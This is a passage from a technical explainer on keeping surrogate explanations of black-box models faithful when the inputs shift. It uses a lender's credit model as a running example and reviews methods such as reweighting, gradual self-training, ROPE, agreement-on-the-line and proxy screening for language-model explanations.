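In the lender's case, two trees that differ only in how they treat the self-employed could disagree on 20% of the old pool and 50% of the new one. Δ is then 30%, the largest value possible here, because Δ never exceeds the total-variation distance. Suppose the best compromise tree h disagrees with f on 6% of the old pool and 10% of the new one, so λ is 16%. The bound then allows disagreement on 56% of applications (10% + 30% + 16%), which guarantees a fidelity of only 44%.

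This is weaker than the 60% from total variation, but the lender can estimate Δ from unlabelled applications. Δ is also smaller than the total-variation distance if the shift involves combinations of features that small trees can't isolate.

The λ term is harder to deal with. In ordinary domain adaptation, it covers both the limits of the model family and any change in the labelling rule. Here f is fixed, so λ reflects only how well a single small tree can imitate f on both pools. The tree may still imitate f poorly, for example if f uses a complicated rule for students. Estimating λ requires f's outputs on the target inputs, and a lender that had those could measure g's fidelity there directly.

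Both bounds are loose because they allow for the worst case, in which the inputs shift towards exactly those on which the surrogate fails. Baek and colleagues note that bounds of this type become looser as the shift grows and don't capture observed trends. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also describes them as loose for deep networks. They are useful for ruling out a large drop in fidelity after a small shift, but they don't predict the actual drop well.

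### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often try to understand a transformer, the kind of neural network used for language models, by simplifying its internal calculations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

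Their main task was to complete sequences of brackets such as "( [ ] { } )", in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. Each test set contained 20,000 sequences of one of these kinds:

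- Familiar structures, in which the pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training but with different types of bracket.
- New structures, divided into sequences of up to 32 brackets and longer ones.
- Deeper nesting than in training.

The second layer of the model finds the matching bracket by attention, which compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways. They compressed the lists to a few dimensions, replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical lists, or made the model attend only to the single best-matching position ("one-hot" attention). The first two simplifications depend on data, and they calculated these from 1,000 training sequences. These are the results for compression and one-hot attention:

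| Test sequences | Original model's accuracy | Compressed version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement with as few as four dimensions | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Considerably lower agreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower agreement, with errors at depths 11 and 12 that the original avoids | Slightly more accurate than the original |

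The simplified versions were misleading in different directions. A compressed version would lead someone to expect the original to fail on sequences that it handles correctly, while the one-hot version would lead them to expect success on some deep sequences that the original gets wrong. The one-hot version also matched the original on every new structure test but diverged from it on deeper sequences, so passing a test on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of fidelity on another.

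Friedman and colleagues found a likely reason for the compressed version's errors. The compressed version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was usually enough on familiar sequences. But it lost finer distinctions that the original used for deeper sequences.

They repeated the experiment on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They compressed one attention component at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

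Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages, and the difference was statistically significant. Agreement fell most for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, with one component compressed to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java but as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This component seems to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Agreement fell less for spaces and keywords, which the model can often predict from the nearby text.

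Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable drop in fidelity. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code often contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on exact matching. An unfamiliar input therefore lowers fidelity when f needs something to handle it that the simplification removed.

A small tree could fail in the same way. If f has a special rule for applicants with income from abroad, and only a few of the lender's 1,000 training queries involved them, a tree with 16 leaves would probably leave the rule out. The omission would hardly affect the original audit, but it would matter if the lender began advertising to recent immigrants.

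The experiment doesn't show how much fidelity a tree would lose. The simplified transformers were edited copies of the originals and kept most of their parts, while a tree has no parts in common with f. On the other hand, the lender trains its tree to match f's outputs, while nobody trained the edited copies to match the originals' outputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured losses for readable surrogates and found the largest for MUSE, followed by LIME and SHAP. The next section covers how they reduced these losses.

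### A linear surrogate outside its range

A readable surrogate can fit well on a narrow range of inputs and fail on a wider one. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on noisy data from the curve y = x sin(x), for x between −4 and 4. The best straight-line surrogate for the network had an R² of about −0.01, slightly worse than always predicting the network's average output.

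The curve is almost straight between x = 0 and x = 2. A line fitted only on that range has an R² of 0.99 there, but at x = 3 it predicts about 3.1, while the curve is at 0.4. An analyst who tested the line only between 0 and 2 would not detect this error.

R² can also fall when the surrogate's errors are no larger, because it equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the network's outputs. When Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts California house values, R² was about 0.70. A mean squared error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.33 would give that figure. If the error stayed the same on a new set of houses but the variance of the network's predictions was 0.20, R² would fall to 0.50. An analyst who compares R² between sets of inputs should therefore also report the size of the errors.

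### Forecasting fidelity from agreement between models

Some methods forecast a model's accuracy on new inputs without labels for them. Earlier research had found that if many models are plotted by their accuracy on source inputs and on target inputs, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that if pairs of neural networks are plotted by how often they agree with each other on source and on target inputs, the points often lie on almost the same line. They called this "agreement-on-the-line" and used it to build a forecasting method.

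The lines are straight on the probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With a slope a and an intercept b, the relation is

probit(target rate) = a × probit(source rate) + b

Measuring agreement between networks needs no labels, so an analyst can run them on the new inputs, fit a line to their agreement and use it to forecast their accuracy. Baek and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of photographs meant to reproduce an older test set. The agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network that is right on 90% of the old photographs, the agreement line gives a forecast of 81.4% on the new ones, while the line fitted to actual accuracy gives 80.6%.

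The method also has a built-in check, because when accuracy did not follow a line, agreement didn't either. These are four of the shifts they tested, with R² showing how well a straight line fits:

| Shift | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
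| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

On eight shifts where the lines fitted well, the better of the two forecasting algorithms had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On the wildlife and tissue images, the average error was about five points.

To forecast fidelity this way, the lender would replace the true labels with f's decisions, so that "accuracy" would mean a surrogate's fidelity to f. The lender could fit many surrogate trees, measure how often pairs of them agree on the old and new applications, and use the resulting line to convert its audited 90% into a forecast for the new pool without querying f again.

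The evidence suggests that this fails for trees. Baek and colleagues also tested random forests, linear models and several other families. Agreement within a family sometimes followed a line, but not the same line as accuracy. The two lines matched reliably only for neural networks. They compared only models from the same family in these tests, so they didn't examine whether agreement between a network and a tree follows any line.

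The match isn't guaranteed for networks either. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a simplified two-layer network, whether disagreement follows a line depends on the size of the network and on which sources of randomness the two models share, such as their training data or their random weights. Even when both lines exist and have the same slope, their intercepts can differ, which would bias a forecast. With a common penalty on large weights, the relation is only approximate.

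The other difficulty is that similar models make similar mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* examined networks lightly adapted from the same large pretrained model. When the adapted versions differed only in the order of their training data, or in which tenth of the data they learned from, they kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs even as their accuracy fell. Giving each version a different random starting point for its final layer largely fixed this. On corrupted photographs, the average error in predicting accuracy from agreement was 15% of the true accuracy with random starting points, compared with 37% for different data orders and 36% for different data subsets.

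If a lender refitted its tree to random subsets of the same 1,000 labels, every tree could easily put young businesses in a leaf with established ones. The trees would then agree with each other about young businesses but all be wrong about f's predictions for them.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy across tree-based models and neural networks. This suggests that models with higher source accuracy tend to do better after a shift in tabular data too. But accuracy measures agreement with true outcomes, so the result doesn't show that fidelity follows a similar trend, or that we could detect one from agreement between surrogates.

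Agreement might still help the lender choose between surrogates, because that requires only a ranking. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked pretrained image models for classifying white blood cells by how often each agreed with the others on unlabelled images. With equal numbers of each cell type, this worked better than ranking by accuracy on the original images. But the study didn't test agreement with unequal numbers, where another label-free method consistently failed. The lender also faces a change in mix, although in its applicants rather than in the correct answers.

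The lender could test the missing case, a network and a tree, on its own models. It could train several neural networks on its repayment records, fit a depth-four tree to each network's decisions on the old pool, and measure how much each tree's fidelity falls on the new pool. This would use no queries to f. If the trees' fidelities on the old and new pools followed a clear line, the lender could use that line to forecast fidelity for f. The forecast would depend on f behaving like the lender's networks on the new applicants, which a few queries to f could check.

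## Building a surrogate for shifted inputs

If fidelity has fallen on the new applications, or probably will fall, the lender can build another surrogate. The lender's options depend on whether it can still query f and whether it has seen the new applications.

| Situation | Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs known, f open to queries | Refit on the new inputs | A few hundred queries | A small tree still can't match f everywhere |
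| New inputs known, no queries | Weight the old labels | Old labels for every kind of new applicant | New kinds of applicant have no old labels |
| Inputs changing gradually, no queries | Gradual self-training | Unlabelled inputs from every stage of the change | Mistakes compound, and g can drift away from f |
| Shift unknown | Train for the worst case (ROPE) | Queries to f on altered old inputs | The real shift is not one that the analyst allowed for |

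### Refitting on the new inputs

The most direct remedy is to query f on a sample of the target inputs and refit the tree. The lender can combine the new labels with the old ones as long as the vendor hasn't changed f.

Suppose the vendor allows 800 more queries after the recession, when half of the applicants are self-employed. The old training labels cover 800 salaried applicants and 200 self-employed ones. If the lender uses 600 queries on randomly chosen self-employed applicants, it will have 800 labels for each group, which matches the new mix. It can use the other 200 to audit the new tree on a random sample, which would measure its fidelity to within about five percentage points. Spreading the 600 training queries over the whole new pool would add fewer self-employed applicants, but it would catch changes the lender hadn't noticed, such as the arrival of students.

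Refitting can't remove the loss that comes from the tree's small size. With only 16 leaves, a tree that matches f better on self-employed applicants may match it worse on salaried ones. Suppose the new tree matches f on 79% of self-employed applicants instead of 70%, but on 92% of salaried applicants instead of 95%. Fidelity rises from 82.5% to 85.5% on the new pool, but would fall from 90% to 89.4% on the old one. The lender could avoid this tradeoff by fitting a separate depth-four tree to each group. Each applicant's explanation would then contain at most one more condition, whether the applicant is self-employed.

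### Weighting the old labels

If the vendor no longer answers queries, the lender can reuse its old labels with the weights from the previous section, 0.625 for a salaried applicant and 2.5 for a self-employed one. The tree learner then adds up weights instead of counting applicants when it compares splits and chooses each leaf's prediction. For example, a leaf with 30 salaried approvals and ten self-employed refusals would predict "approve" without the weights. With them, the approvals count for 18.75 and the refusals for 25, so the leaf predicts "refuse" unless the learner splits it.

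Weighting changes where the tree is accurate but adds no information about f. If some small tree matched f on every input, it would be the best fit under any weights. Weights matter because no such tree exists, so every small tree disagrees with f on some inputs, and the weights affect which ones.

Unequal weights also make the labels less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

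(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the lender's 1,000 labels, this is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640. The weighted tree is therefore about as vulnerable to chance as one fitted to 640 equally weighted labels.

Weighting fails for students because they have no labels to weight, and it becomes unreliable when many features change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, note that the ratio q(x)/p(x) often grows exponentially with the number of features. If an applicant has ten independent features and each of their values has become twice as common, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a single label can dominate the fit. Capping the weights prevents this but leaves the applicants who have become common underrepresented in the training data.

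Kumar and colleagues also point out that weighting assumes the labelling rule is the same for source and target inputs. This assumption holds for a fixed f if g receives everything that f uses.

### Self-training through a gradual shift

When the inputs change in stages, an analyst can update a model in stages too. Kumar and colleagues call this gradual self-training:

1. Fit a model to the labelled source inputs.
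2. Use it to label unlabelled inputs from the next stage.
3. Fit a new model to those labels.
4. Repeat with the new model until the target inputs are reached.

Ordinary self-training on the target inputs starts from a model that may mislabel most of them. If the inputs shift only slightly at each step, the current model should still label most of them correctly, so the next model learns from mostly correct labels.

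Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated data, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on photographs of US high-school seniors. The task with the photographs was to predict gender, and the pictures ran from 1905 to 1973. These are the percentages of target inputs that each model classified correctly:

| Training | Simulated data | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
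| Source labels only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on target inputs | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all stages pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the stages clearly mattered, because pooling the same kinds of input worked much less well on the digits.

The inputs themselves have to change gradually. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept the same upright and rotated digits but replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures, each containing a few more rotated digits than the last. Gradual self-training then classified 33.5% of the target digits correctly, about the same as self-training directly on the target. The lender's recession is a change of this kind because it brings in more self-employed applicants rather than gradually turning salaried applicants into self-employed ones. A slow rise in everyone's income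 would suit the method better.

#### How errors grow

For linear models, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a model can deteriorate at each step. Their measure of loss penalises both wrong answers and correct answers too close to the boundary, so it is never lower than the error rate. Write ρ for the furthest that any input has to move in one step and 1/R for the margin that the model tries to keep between its boundary and the data. If ρ is smaller than the margin, then

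new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any permitted model could achieve on the new inputs. Suppose each step covers a fifth of the margin, α* is zero and unlabelled inputs are unlimited. The multiplier is 2/0.8 = 2.5. A model that starts with a loss of 1% could have a loss of up to 2.5% after one step, 6.3% after two, 15.6% after three and 39% after four. After five steps the limit is 98%, which guarantees almost nothing.

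Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts in which the loss does grow this way, roughly doubling every two steps, so that a loss of 1% becomes at least 16% after ten steps.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a less pessimistic bound under different assumptions. Errors from each step are added instead of multiplied:

target error ≤ source error + a constant × T × (Δ + 1/√n) + smaller terms

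Here T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between one stage and the next, and n is the number of unlabelled inputs per stage. If the constant were 1, Δ were 1% and n were 10,000, each step would add two percentage points, so a 1% error would grow to about 11% after five steps.

The bound also implies that there is a best number of steps. Splitting the same total shift into more steps makes each one smaller, but every refit adds sampling error. In four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. One was a tabular dataset with 54 features for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land.

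Neither theory covers decision trees. Kumar and colleagues' theory covers linear models. Wang and colleagues' theory requires outputs that change gradually with the input, but a tree's output jumps at every threshold. The experiments used neural networks and, for the simulated data, logistic regression.

A tree may not adapt at all. Kumar and colleagues found that a model needs both hard labels and regularisation to adapt; in their theory, regularisation limits the size of the model's weights. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. As in ordinary self-training, a model that already matches its own labels need not change unless something forces it to keep a margin, and limiting a tree's depth doesn't do this.

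Newer methods perform better on the same kinds of data. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on the photographs. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes noisy or imperfect intermediate data as a remaining challenge.

#### When the target is the black box

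All of these results measure agreement with the true label. A model that becomes more accurate on shifted inputs can become a worse surrogate for f, because f doesn't adapt. Suppose f were the network trained only on upright digits, which is right on 31.9% of the rotated ones, and g were the gradually self-trained network, which is right on 87.9%. By the triangle inequality, g would disagree with f on at least 56% of the rotated digits.

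The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose applicants' incomes cluster around 20,000 and 40,000, and f refuses anyone below 30,000. If inflation gradually raises all incomes by 60%, the clusters move to 32,000 and 64,000, and f approves nearly everyone. A surrogate that keeps its boundary midway between the clusters would move its cut-off to 48,000 and wrongly predict that f refuses the poorer cluster. This updated surrogate might predict repayment better than f does, but the original surrogate, with its cut-off still at 30,000, would describe f correctly.

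Kumar and colleagues also assume that the share of inputs in each class stays the same. At the earlier refusal rates of 25% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed, the lender's recession would raise f's overall refusal rate from 30% to 37.5%, which breaks the assumption even though f hasn't changed. A lender that can't query f should therefore probably prefer weighting to gradual self-training, at least for applicants like those in its old data.

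### Training for an unknown shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed ROPE for cases where the analyst has to finish the surrogate before anyone knows how the inputs will change. ROPE builds linear models and sets of if-then rules, so unlike the results for gradual self-training, its results are about readable surrogates and their fidelity to f.

#### The objective and its upper bound

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average mismatch with f on the source inputs. ROPE aims to minimise the average mismatch under the worst shift from a permitted set:

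g = arg min, over readable models, of [ max over δ of E over p_δ(x) of ℓ(g(x), f(x)) ]

Each δ is a list of changes, one per feature, and p_δ is the source distribution after adding δ to every input. For example, one δ might raise every applicant's income by the same amount and leave the other features unchanged.

Finding the worst shift for the whole population can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound instead:

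E over p(x) of [ max over δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

The upper bound is at least as large as the disagreement under the worst single shift because it allows a different worst shift for each applicant. Suppose g is wrong about half of the applicants if all incomes rise and about the other half if all incomes fall. The worst single shift produces 50% disagreement, but the upper bound is 100%. A low bound therefore guarantees low disagreement under every permitted shift, but ROPE may lose fidelity by guarding against combinations of changes that no single shift would cause.

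The bound also limits how often g and f respond differently to a change in one feature. If ROPE reduces the bound to 5%, then by the 2ε result described earlier, their responses to any one permitted change differ for at most 10% of applicants. A surrogate that relied on the wrong one of two coinciding features could not meet this limit if the permitted shifts were large enough to separate the two features.

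#### The permitted shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted ROPE to withstand changes to a few features at a time, since users often ask what would happen if a few facts were different. To make computation easier, they instead limit the total change across all features to s₀ and the change in any single feature to δ_max. If an analyst measures features in standard deviations and sets s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 1, a shift could move two features by one standard deviation each, or four by half a standard deviation each.

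These limits don't cover the lender's recession, which changes how many applicants are self-employed instead of shifting every applicant's data by the same amount. ROPE could still help if the applicants who become more common resemble slightly altered versions of the old ones. But the limits give no protection for students if no small change to an old application would make it resemble a student's.

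#### Fitting the surrogate

ROPE uses adversarial training for linear surrogates. It takes a source input, finds the permitted shift that seems to increase the mismatch most, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the mismatch at the shifted input. To choose the shift, it uses the rate at which the mismatch changes with each feature. That rate depends partly on how f's output changes, which an analyst can't calculate directly from yes-or-no decisions.

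Rule sets have no weights to adjust gradually, so ROPE samples several shifts at random. If a rule predicts "refuse" for an applicant, ROPE counts a disagreement when f approves at least one of the applicant's altered copies. It then searches for a limited number of rules that cover many applicants with few disagreements. If an applicant is close to f's cut-off, f may approve one altered copy and refuse another, which counts as a disagreement whichever answer the rule predicts. ROPE therefore favours rules that cover applicants far from the cut-off.

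ROPE works without target inputs but requires querying f on altered source inputs. With ten altered copies of each application, the lender's 1,000 training queries would cover only 100 applicants. Some altered copies may also describe applicants who could not exist.

#### The bail, school and health experiments

Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 31,000 defendants from two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two California counties. In each case they built the explanations on data from one place and tested them on data from the other. The main black box was a five-layer neural network.

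They built ROPE surrogates in two forms. The single version fits one logistic regression or one rule set to everyone. The multi-model version divides the data into clusters, fits a surrogate to each, and applies to every new input the surrogate whose representative case is nearest. These are the fidelities on the original and shifted data:

| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
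| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, single logistic | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, single rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

LIME, SHAP and MUSE lost 12% to 23% of their original fidelity, while the ROPE versions lost 0% to 7%. But a small loss doesn't make a surrogate good, because an applicant or defendant who needs an explanation after the shift depends on its final fidelity. On the shifted bail data, the single logistic model matched the black box on 59% of defendants, fewer than LIME (64%) or SHAP (66%). It lost little because it had matched the black box on only 61% before the shift.

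ROPE's multi-model versions provide stronger evidence for the method, with fidelities of 0.74 and 0.77 on the shifted bail data. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same number of local models, so ROPE's advantage doesn't come from having more of them. It could still come partly from fitting each model to a whole cluster, whereas LIME and SHAP fit theirs around individual cases. The published experiments don't compare ROPE with ordinary logistic regressions or rule sets fitted to the same clusters, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of worst-case training.

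The ranking of the single models also depends on the black box. With a support vector machine as the black box, the single logistic model scored 0.79 on the shifted bail data, ahead of LIME (0.71) and SHAP (0.73). It had scored 0.81 on the original data, so one linear model could imitate this black box fairly well. With boosted trees, the single logistic model again scored lower than both, at 0.57 against 0.61.

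In simulations, Lakkaraju and colleagues separately changed the correlations between features, their averages and their variances. When the correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, while LIME, SHAP and MUSE lost much more. When the averages changed, LIME and SHAP performed more like ROPE than like MUSE, which lost fidelity even after small changes. ROPE's advantage was clearest when the shift separated features that used to occur together.

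### Graph networks and language-model features

Two recent methods also adapt explanations to unfamiliar inputs, but neither produces a readable surrogate.

#### STORE

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues study a shift caused by the explanation method itself. A graph neural network classifies graphs such as molecules, in which edges represent bonds between atoms. To explain a classification, many methods give every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and search for a small set of edges that preserves the network's output. But the network was trained on graphs whose edges were either present or absent, so the weighted graphs are unlike its training data.

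STORE first uses an existing explanation method to pick out the edges that seem important. It gives these edges higher random weights than the others, trains a second network on both the ordinary and the weighted graphs, and explains that network instead of the original. It repeats this up to three times, keeping 90%, 70% and then 50% of the edges as important.

Chen and colleagues scored explanations by how well they ranked the edges known to determine the true label, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the most common type of network in their tests, STORE raised the average score in 23 of 25 combinations of explanation method and dataset. On molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, it raised one method's score from 0.533 to 0.774 but lowered another's from 0.799 to 0.783. The scores varied widely between runs, often by more than the improvement.

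STORE trains the second network on true labels, so that network can learn to use features that the original doesn't. The two networks agreed on 93.5% of the test graphs in a synthetic dataset, but on only 80.3% and 82.8% in two sets of molecules. Chen and colleagues prove that both networks share the same explanation if each is nearly as accurate as possible and the task has only one valid explanation. The second condition fails when two features coincide, because either could explain the labels. Training the second network on the original network's outputs for unweighted graphs would suit fidelity better, although it would not guarantee that the two networks use the same edges.

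#### The geometry-adaptive explainer

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train an explainer to rewrite each list as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary, and try to give each direction a readable meaning. On unfamiliar text, the model may use directions that the dictionary represents poorly.

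The method first rotates the dictionary towards the main directions in the new activations, then refits it to reconstruct those activations more accurately. The same features stay active with the same strengths, but their directions change. This requires about 2,000 unlabelled activations and took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small, compared with 39 minutes for retraining the explainer.

Lim and colleagues define the "faithfulness gap" as the distance between the dictionary's main directions and those of the new activations. They prove that this gap limits how much activation the dictionary loses beyond the unavoidable minimum for its number of main directions:

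(γ/2) × gap² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) × gap²

λ₁ and λ_d measure how strongly the new activations vary, relative to zero, along their strongest and weakest directions. γ is the drop in strength between the last direction kept and the first one left out. In a test with prompts designed to induce false answers, the method reduced the gap from 7.63 to 1.59, which lowers the upper limit on the excess loss to about 1/23 of its former value. Another result bounds the excess loss after adaptation in terms of two errors, one from estimating the new directions and one from moving away from them during the refit.

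In the same test, normalised comprehensiveness rose from 0.74 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival method. This score is based on deleting dictionary features instead of parts of the input. The theorem doesn't guarantee the improvement, because it limits only lost activation, not errors about what the output depends on. When Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary without refitting it, the gap closed completely but comprehensiveness fell to 0.44. Refitting without the rotation raised comprehensiveness to 0.85 but left a gap of 5.88.

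## Using the surrogate after deployment

Once the lender puts its tree into use, f decides each application and g supplies the explanation. Some of these explanations will be wrong, so the lender needs a procedure for deciding when to show one:

1. Compare g's decision with f's. If they differ, withhold the tree's explanation.
2. Find the audited applications that most resemble this one. If there are too few, or if g often disagreed with f on them, withhold the explanation.
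3. Otherwise, show the conditions on the application's path through the tree.

Step 1 needs no extra query, because f has to decide every live application anyway. At the refusal rates used earlier, f refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants, 200 salaried and 100 self-employed. The tree also refuses 180 of those salaried applicants but only 50 of the self-employed ones. Step 1 therefore leaves 70 refused applicants without an explanation, and 50 of them are self-employed.

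The lender still has to give all 70 applicants the reasons for their refusals. It could ask the vendor for them. It could also change one fact at a time on each application, query f again and report any change that turns the refusal into an approval.

### What the two checks miss

If the lender shows an explanation only when g and f agree, those explanations will have 100% fidelity, however bad the tree is. In the earlier example with ten loan applicants, f tests time in the job, a surrogate tests debt, and the two agree on six people. All six explanations would pass the agreement check but give the wrong reason.

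The agreement check can also pass explanations from a leaf where the tree is hardly better than guessing. Suppose f refuses 55 of the 100 applicants in a leaf. The tree predicts "refuse" for all 100, so 55 pass the check, and the lender tells each of them that the conditions on the path were the reason. But f approved 45 people who met the same conditions, so those conditions can't have been enough for a refusal. Step 2 can catch this if the lender counts audited agreement separately for each leaf. With 16 leaves, an audit of 400 applications covers about 25 per leaf, which is enough to expose a leaf like this one but not to tell 90% agreement from 95%.

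An input's closeness to known data is only a weak sign that its explanation is good. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding when to withhold a poor explanation, including scoring each input by its closeness to known data or by the model's confidence in its prediction. The paper measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that a good explanation scores higher than a poor one, so guessing gives 0.5. On breast-cancer data, closeness scored 0.61 and confidence 0.62. On sleep recordings, closeness scored 0.54 and confidence 0.24. Both did slightly worse than guessing when football fans judged explanations of a model that predicts goals. The paper's own method, which learns from examples of good and poor explanations, scored 0.67 to 0.99 on five benchmark datasets and 0.64 on the football data.

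These scores don't measure faithfulness alone, because an explanation counted as good only if it was also stable and plausible. On some datasets, Stradiotti and colleagues judged plausibility partly by which features should be irrelevant on fairness grounds. An explanation could therefore count as poor even if it correctly showed that the model relied on such a feature. This does limited harm in their system, because when the explanation is withheld, the model also withholds its prediction and a person decides instead. If a lender kept f's decision and withheld only the explanation, it would hide the model's reliance on that feature from an auditor who needs to know about it.

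The resemblance check is most useful to the lender for identifying applicants the audit has no evidence about, such as students. Neither check can detect when a surrogate uses the wrong one of two features that usually coincide. To detect this, the lender has to query f on altered applications.

### Screen-and-apply for language models

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of checks to explain expensive language models. LIME and SHAP query a model on about 1,000 altered copies of each prompt, so explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts can cost more than $100. The paper's screen-and-apply method instead explains a cheaper proxy model and uses that explanation for the expensive one. The proxy isn't readable itself and was not trained to imitate the expensive model.

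Before using a proxy on a new task, the analyst screens it:

1. Draw an input on which the two models give the same answer.
2. Explain each model's answer. Each explanation is a simple local model that predicts answers to altered copies of the input.
3. Measure how often each explanation correctly predicts the expensive model's answers to those copies. Call the results q_proxy and q_own.
4. Calculate d = q_proxy − 0.9 × q_own, and a 95% confidence interval for the average of d so far.
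5. Accept the proxy if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise draw another input, up to a maximum of 50, and reject the proxy if the result is still unclear.

If the surrogate passes, the analyst uses its explanations on every input where it agrees with the black-box model. Where the two disagree, the analyst explains the black-box model directly.

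Checking the interval after every draw gives a poor proxy more chances to pass by luck, so the true error rate can exceed the nominal one. In practice, though, an average of 98.9% of the proxies that passed did meet the 90% standard.

#### What "over 90% fidelity" measures

The reported fidelity of over 90% is relative to explanations of the expensive model itself. On exam questions, explanations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers to 80.8% of altered prompts. Explanations of GPT-4o correctly predicted 88.0%, so the proxy's explanations were 92% as accurate.

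On the chemistry questions, Qwen's explanations predicted only 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. The agreement check, which keeps only the questions on which the two models agree, raised Qwen's figure to 73.4%. That is 91% of GPT-4o's score, but Qwen's explanations still mispredicted more than a quarter of the answers.

Passing the screen therefore shows only that a proxy's explanations do well enough on average over one task, and any particular explanation may still be wrong. The standard for passing may also be low. If GPT-4o's own explanations predicted only 60% of its answers, a proxy could pass with 54%. GPT-4o's own explanations were wrong for about a fifth of the altered chemistry prompts, although Liu and colleagues describe explaining the expensive model directly as a guarantee of fidelity. The altered prompts have words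 missing, so they may also be unlike anything the models normally receive. The analyst has to repeat the screening if either model changes or the task starts to include new kinds of prompt.

#### What it costs

The reported average cost of explaining GPT-4o with proxies is 9.5% of the original cost, including the screening and the direct explanations needed where the models disagree. This average matches the published results only if proxies that run on the analyst's own computer count as free. With proxies at commercial prices, the average is about 12.6%. The cost also depends on the task, and explaining answers to exam questions cost about 18% of the original even with free proxies.

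This screening would be impractical for the lender because a single explanation of f would take 1,000 queries, the lender's whole training budget. The lender can still test explanations on altered inputs, but with a few changed facts per application instead of a thousand random changes.

### Monitoring

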